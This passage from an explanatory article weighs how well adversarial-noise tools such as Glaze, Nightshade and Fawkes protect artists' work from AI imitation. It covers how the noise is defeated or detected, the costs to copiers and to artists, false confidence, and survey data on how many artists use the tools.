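2. The copier acts later, and may use a model or cleaning method that didn't exist when the artist posted the picture.
3. Sooner or later, one of those methods will defeat the noise.
4. The artist therefore can't rely on the protection to last.

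The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third is a prediction. To test it, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed noise against four of the best image classifiers of 2015. The noise also fooled other classifiers of that period, but it had almost no effect on later ones. LowKey, a tool like Fawkes, worked on every standard facial recognition model they tested, but it failed against a version of CLIP they had trained on faces. Nobody had designed these newer models to resist the noise, so a company could defeat it just by upgrading.

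The evidence on image generators mostly fits the prediction, although the results for fine-tuning on SDXL conflict. Hönig and colleagues point out that their most successful methods for cleaning images protected by Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth used only techniques that were available before those protections came out, so copiers didn't have to wait for new ones.

Part of the original argument applies less well to art. In the facial recognition tests, a single unprotected photo greatly weakened a person's protection, because the system matches a new photo to the most similar one it has stored. A generator fine-tuned on 20 pictures learns from all of them, so one unprotected picture helps the copier less. But an image editor that needs only one reference picture is closer to the facial recognition case.

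Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also note that a company could use only photos posted before the first protection tools existed. A copier could do the same with an established artist's older work. Shan and colleagues give the example of the painter Kelly McKernan, who had more than 50 paintings in LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators. Fine-tuning may need fewer than half that many, so even perfect noise on new paintings wouldn't protect the style of the old ones. An artist who is just starting out has much more to gain.

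### The Glaze team's reply

Glaze's developers agree that their noise may eventually fail. On Glaze's website, they cite Radiya-Dixit and colleagues on this point and present the tool as a stopgap until the law catches up. In their response to Hönig and colleagues, they disagree about what artists should conclude, arguing that people are much better off with antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters even though these can fail too. They say artists are losing work now, so a tool that prevents some of the copying is valuable even if someone breaks it later. When that happens, they plan to study the attack and improve the tool, and they expect artists to "re-glaze their images as needed". They think their critics underestimate how much effort artists will make.

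Even a temporary protection can be worth a lot to an artist. Suppose imitations would cost an illustrator $3,000 a year in lost commissions, and Glaze prevents them for two years. The illustrator keeps $6,000 in commissions, even if every protected picture becomes usable after that.

The comparison with antivirus software works less well for updates, because an updated virus scanner can recheck old files, but an artist can't update files on a copier's computer. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested what happens when someone switches to a better tool after using an older one on some of their photos. The model that version 1.0 of Fawkes targeted misidentified a person every time when all of their photos carried noise from that version, but only 6% of the time when half still carried noise from the older version.

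Reposting a picture with newer noise helps only against copiers who don't have the old file. Someone who discovers an artist next year will probably get the new versions from the artist's portfolio, unless they look in an archive. Reposting could also affect some training sets. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), the organization behind LAION-5B says it only indexes links and doesn't store the images. If an artist puts the new file at the old web address, anyone who later downloads the picture through that link will get the version with newer noise.

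### Which copiers would give up

Shawn Shan, the lead student on Glaze, compared it to a firewall in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*. He said people can get around firewalls, but firewalls still stop many attacks. How much copying Glaze stops depends on how many copiers make no special effort to get around it, and there seem to be no figures on that. Some copiers may also defeat the noise without trying, because an ordinary training script weakened Glaze and a newer generator may have an encoder the noise wasn't made for.

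For an individual, removing the protection mainly takes time. Noisy upscaling takes about an hour for one artist's pictures, plus the time to find and install the software. That may be enough to deter someone who wants a few pictures for fun. They might instead pick an unprotected artist with a similar style, in which case the protection only moves the harm to that artist.

An hour spent removing the noise won't deter someone who wants to imitate a particular artist for money. If the copier expects to earn $500 from the imitations and values their time at $20 an hour, cleaning the pictures would have to take about 25 hours before it stopped being worthwhile. And once one copier has trained a good LoRA on the cleaned pictures and posted it online, others can use it without cleaning any themselves.

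A company that scrapes billions of pictures doesn't need any particular artist, so its costs are different. At the speed of the DiffPure test described earlier, one graphics card takes about 45 seconds to clean a picture. If an hour on such a card costs $2, cleaning costs about 2.5 cents per picture. That cost alone would make licensing cheaper only if a licence cost less than 2.5 cents.

The company could save even more by detecting protected pictures and leaving them out. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on photos of just 25 people that found 99.8% of photos protected with Fawkes or LowKey. LightShed later detected Nightshade images about as well. If 10 million pictures in a set of 5 billion carried noise, the company would lose 0.2% of its data by discarding them, and it would have little reason to change how it collects the rest. Nightshade's aim of making scraping costly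 therefore seems to require noise that is very common or hard to detect.

Glaze's developers told ABC News that lawsuits and regulation might change how the largest companies behave, but that smaller companies outside the United States might ignore them, and the tools would still be useful against those companies. OpenAI has called artists' use of Glaze and Nightshade "abuse", according to 80 Level, a news site for digital artists. The remark shows that OpenAI dislikes the tools, but it isn't evidence that they have damaged its models.

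Asking large companies to stay away may work better than noise. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI companies' web crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the crawlers it doesn't want. Most of the large companies' crawlers that collect training data obeyed it, with ByteDance's as the main exception. The file doesn't change how the art looks, but 59% of the artists surveyed had never heard of it, and most artists' websites run on services that don't let them edit it. It also doesn't stop a person from saving pictures by hand and fine-tuning a model on them, which Glaze is designed to counter.

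### Does false confidence make artists worse off?

Hönig and colleagues warn that an insecure tool may mislead artists into thinking it is safe to release work, which could leave them worse off than if they had been cautious. Their claim is narrower than the view the Glaze team attributes to its critics, that imperfect protection is worse than none. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had already given the same warning about people who would otherwise never have put their photos online.

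An imperfect tool leaves an artist worse off only if the artist posts something because of the tool and the real risk is too high to justify posting it. Suppose a new series would bring in $1,000 of commissions, and a successful imitation would cost the artist $5,000. Posting is worthwhile if the chance of imitation is below 20%. The artist thinks the chance is 30% without Glaze and 10% with it, so they post the series with Glaze.

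| Real chance of imitation with Glaze | Average loss from imitation | Average result of posting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 | $500 gain |
| 15% | $750 | $250 gain |
| 25% | $1,250 | $250 loss |

At 15%, the artist has overestimated the tool but is still right to post. The false confidence does harm only at 25%. An artist who would have posted the series anyway loses only time and image quality by overestimating Glaze.

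No study seems to have measured whether artists post more once they have a protection tool. Indirect evidence suggests many stay cautious. Of the 203 artists in the survey by Liu and colleagues, 83% had done something to protect themselves from AI, and 71% of those used Glaze. Other common measures were posting less work and posting it at lower resolution. Renato Roldan, a storyboard artist who uses Glaze, told ABC News that he hesitates to update his portfolio as often as he used to. But the survey results don't show whether the Glaze users were the ones who posted less, and any who did might have posted even less without it.

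Artists also seem willing to use measures they don't fully trust. In the same survey, 47% had adopted robots.txt or were interested in doing so, despite widespread doubt that AI companies would respect it. Shan has also warned artists not to "blindly trust" his tools.

Artists find it harder to judge how well their own pictures are protected, because they rarely see what a copier's model produces. WebGlaze, the online version of Glaze, used to check automatically whether the noise was strong enough. The Glaze team removed this check after finding that it measured how much of the target style appeared in the imitations, but not how much of the artist's own style remained, so some artists had received weaker protection than the check indicated. WebGlaze now recommends a strength based on the general type of art.

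### What protection costs the artist

Glaze's noise is most visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, although its developers say version 2.0 greatly improved this. Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers and makes art for video games, uses both Glaze and Nightshade. She told Scientific American that the visible changes are "not my favorite thing" but a "necessary sacrifice". The artist who made a picture is more likely than anyone else to notice these changes.

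Zakuga also said that protecting a single picture can take hours. Glaze's developers reported a much shorter time in 2023, 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. Zakuga's pictures may take longer because she runs two tools or because of her computer. The developers had expected artists to work on desktop computers, but learned that many used tablets, phones or older machines without a suitable graphics card. WebGlaze processes artists' images for free, but it requires an invitation and has daily and weekly limits.

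Protecting a portfolio of 500 pictures at 7.3 minutes each takes about 61 hours, and an artist who follows the advice to re-glaze would have to repeat this whenever a new version improves the protection. According to Glaze's website, the tool also does less, or nothing, for styles that base models can already imitate well, such as popular kinds of anime.

### How many artists use the tools, and why

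By March 2025, people had downloaded Glaze more than 5 million times and Nightshade more than 2 million times, according to Chicago magazine. The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) put the combined total at almost nine million that June. The number of users is probably much smaller, because one person may download several versions.

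Based on Liu and colleagues' figures, about 120 of their 203 participants, or 59%, used Glaze. The share among artists in general is probably lower, because the team recruited participants through artists' own networks, where concern about AI may be unusually strong, and two of Glaze's developers worked on the study. In Shan and colleagues' original survey, more than 88% of artists said they would like to use Glaze, but processing a whole portfolio takes much more effort than expressing interest in a survey.

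Artists give several reasons for using the tools, some of which don't depend on the noise working every time. Karla Ortiz, the first artist to publicly post a picture treated with Glaze, told ABC News that the issue "all boils down to consent". The fantasy illustrator Kim Van Deun prefers Nightshade because she expects it to have more impact than Glaze, according to Chicago magazine. Heather Zheng, who co-leads the lab behind both tools, told the magazine she would like them to show young people "that they have agency".

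The tools can prevent only some of artists' financial losses to generative AI. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professional artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those who answered, 80% felt they were competing with generative AI and 54% said it had reduced their income. The survey may have attracted artists with especially negative experiences. Much of this competition doesn't require copying a particular artist. A client who is happy with any AI-generated book cover can get one without using a protected picture.

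Zakuga's losses are closer to what Glaze is meant to prevent. Several potential clients left her waiting list and instead used AI-generated pictures that often resembled her dark, ethereal style. She plans to keep using both tools for as long as she can, and calls them "the best solution we have now".
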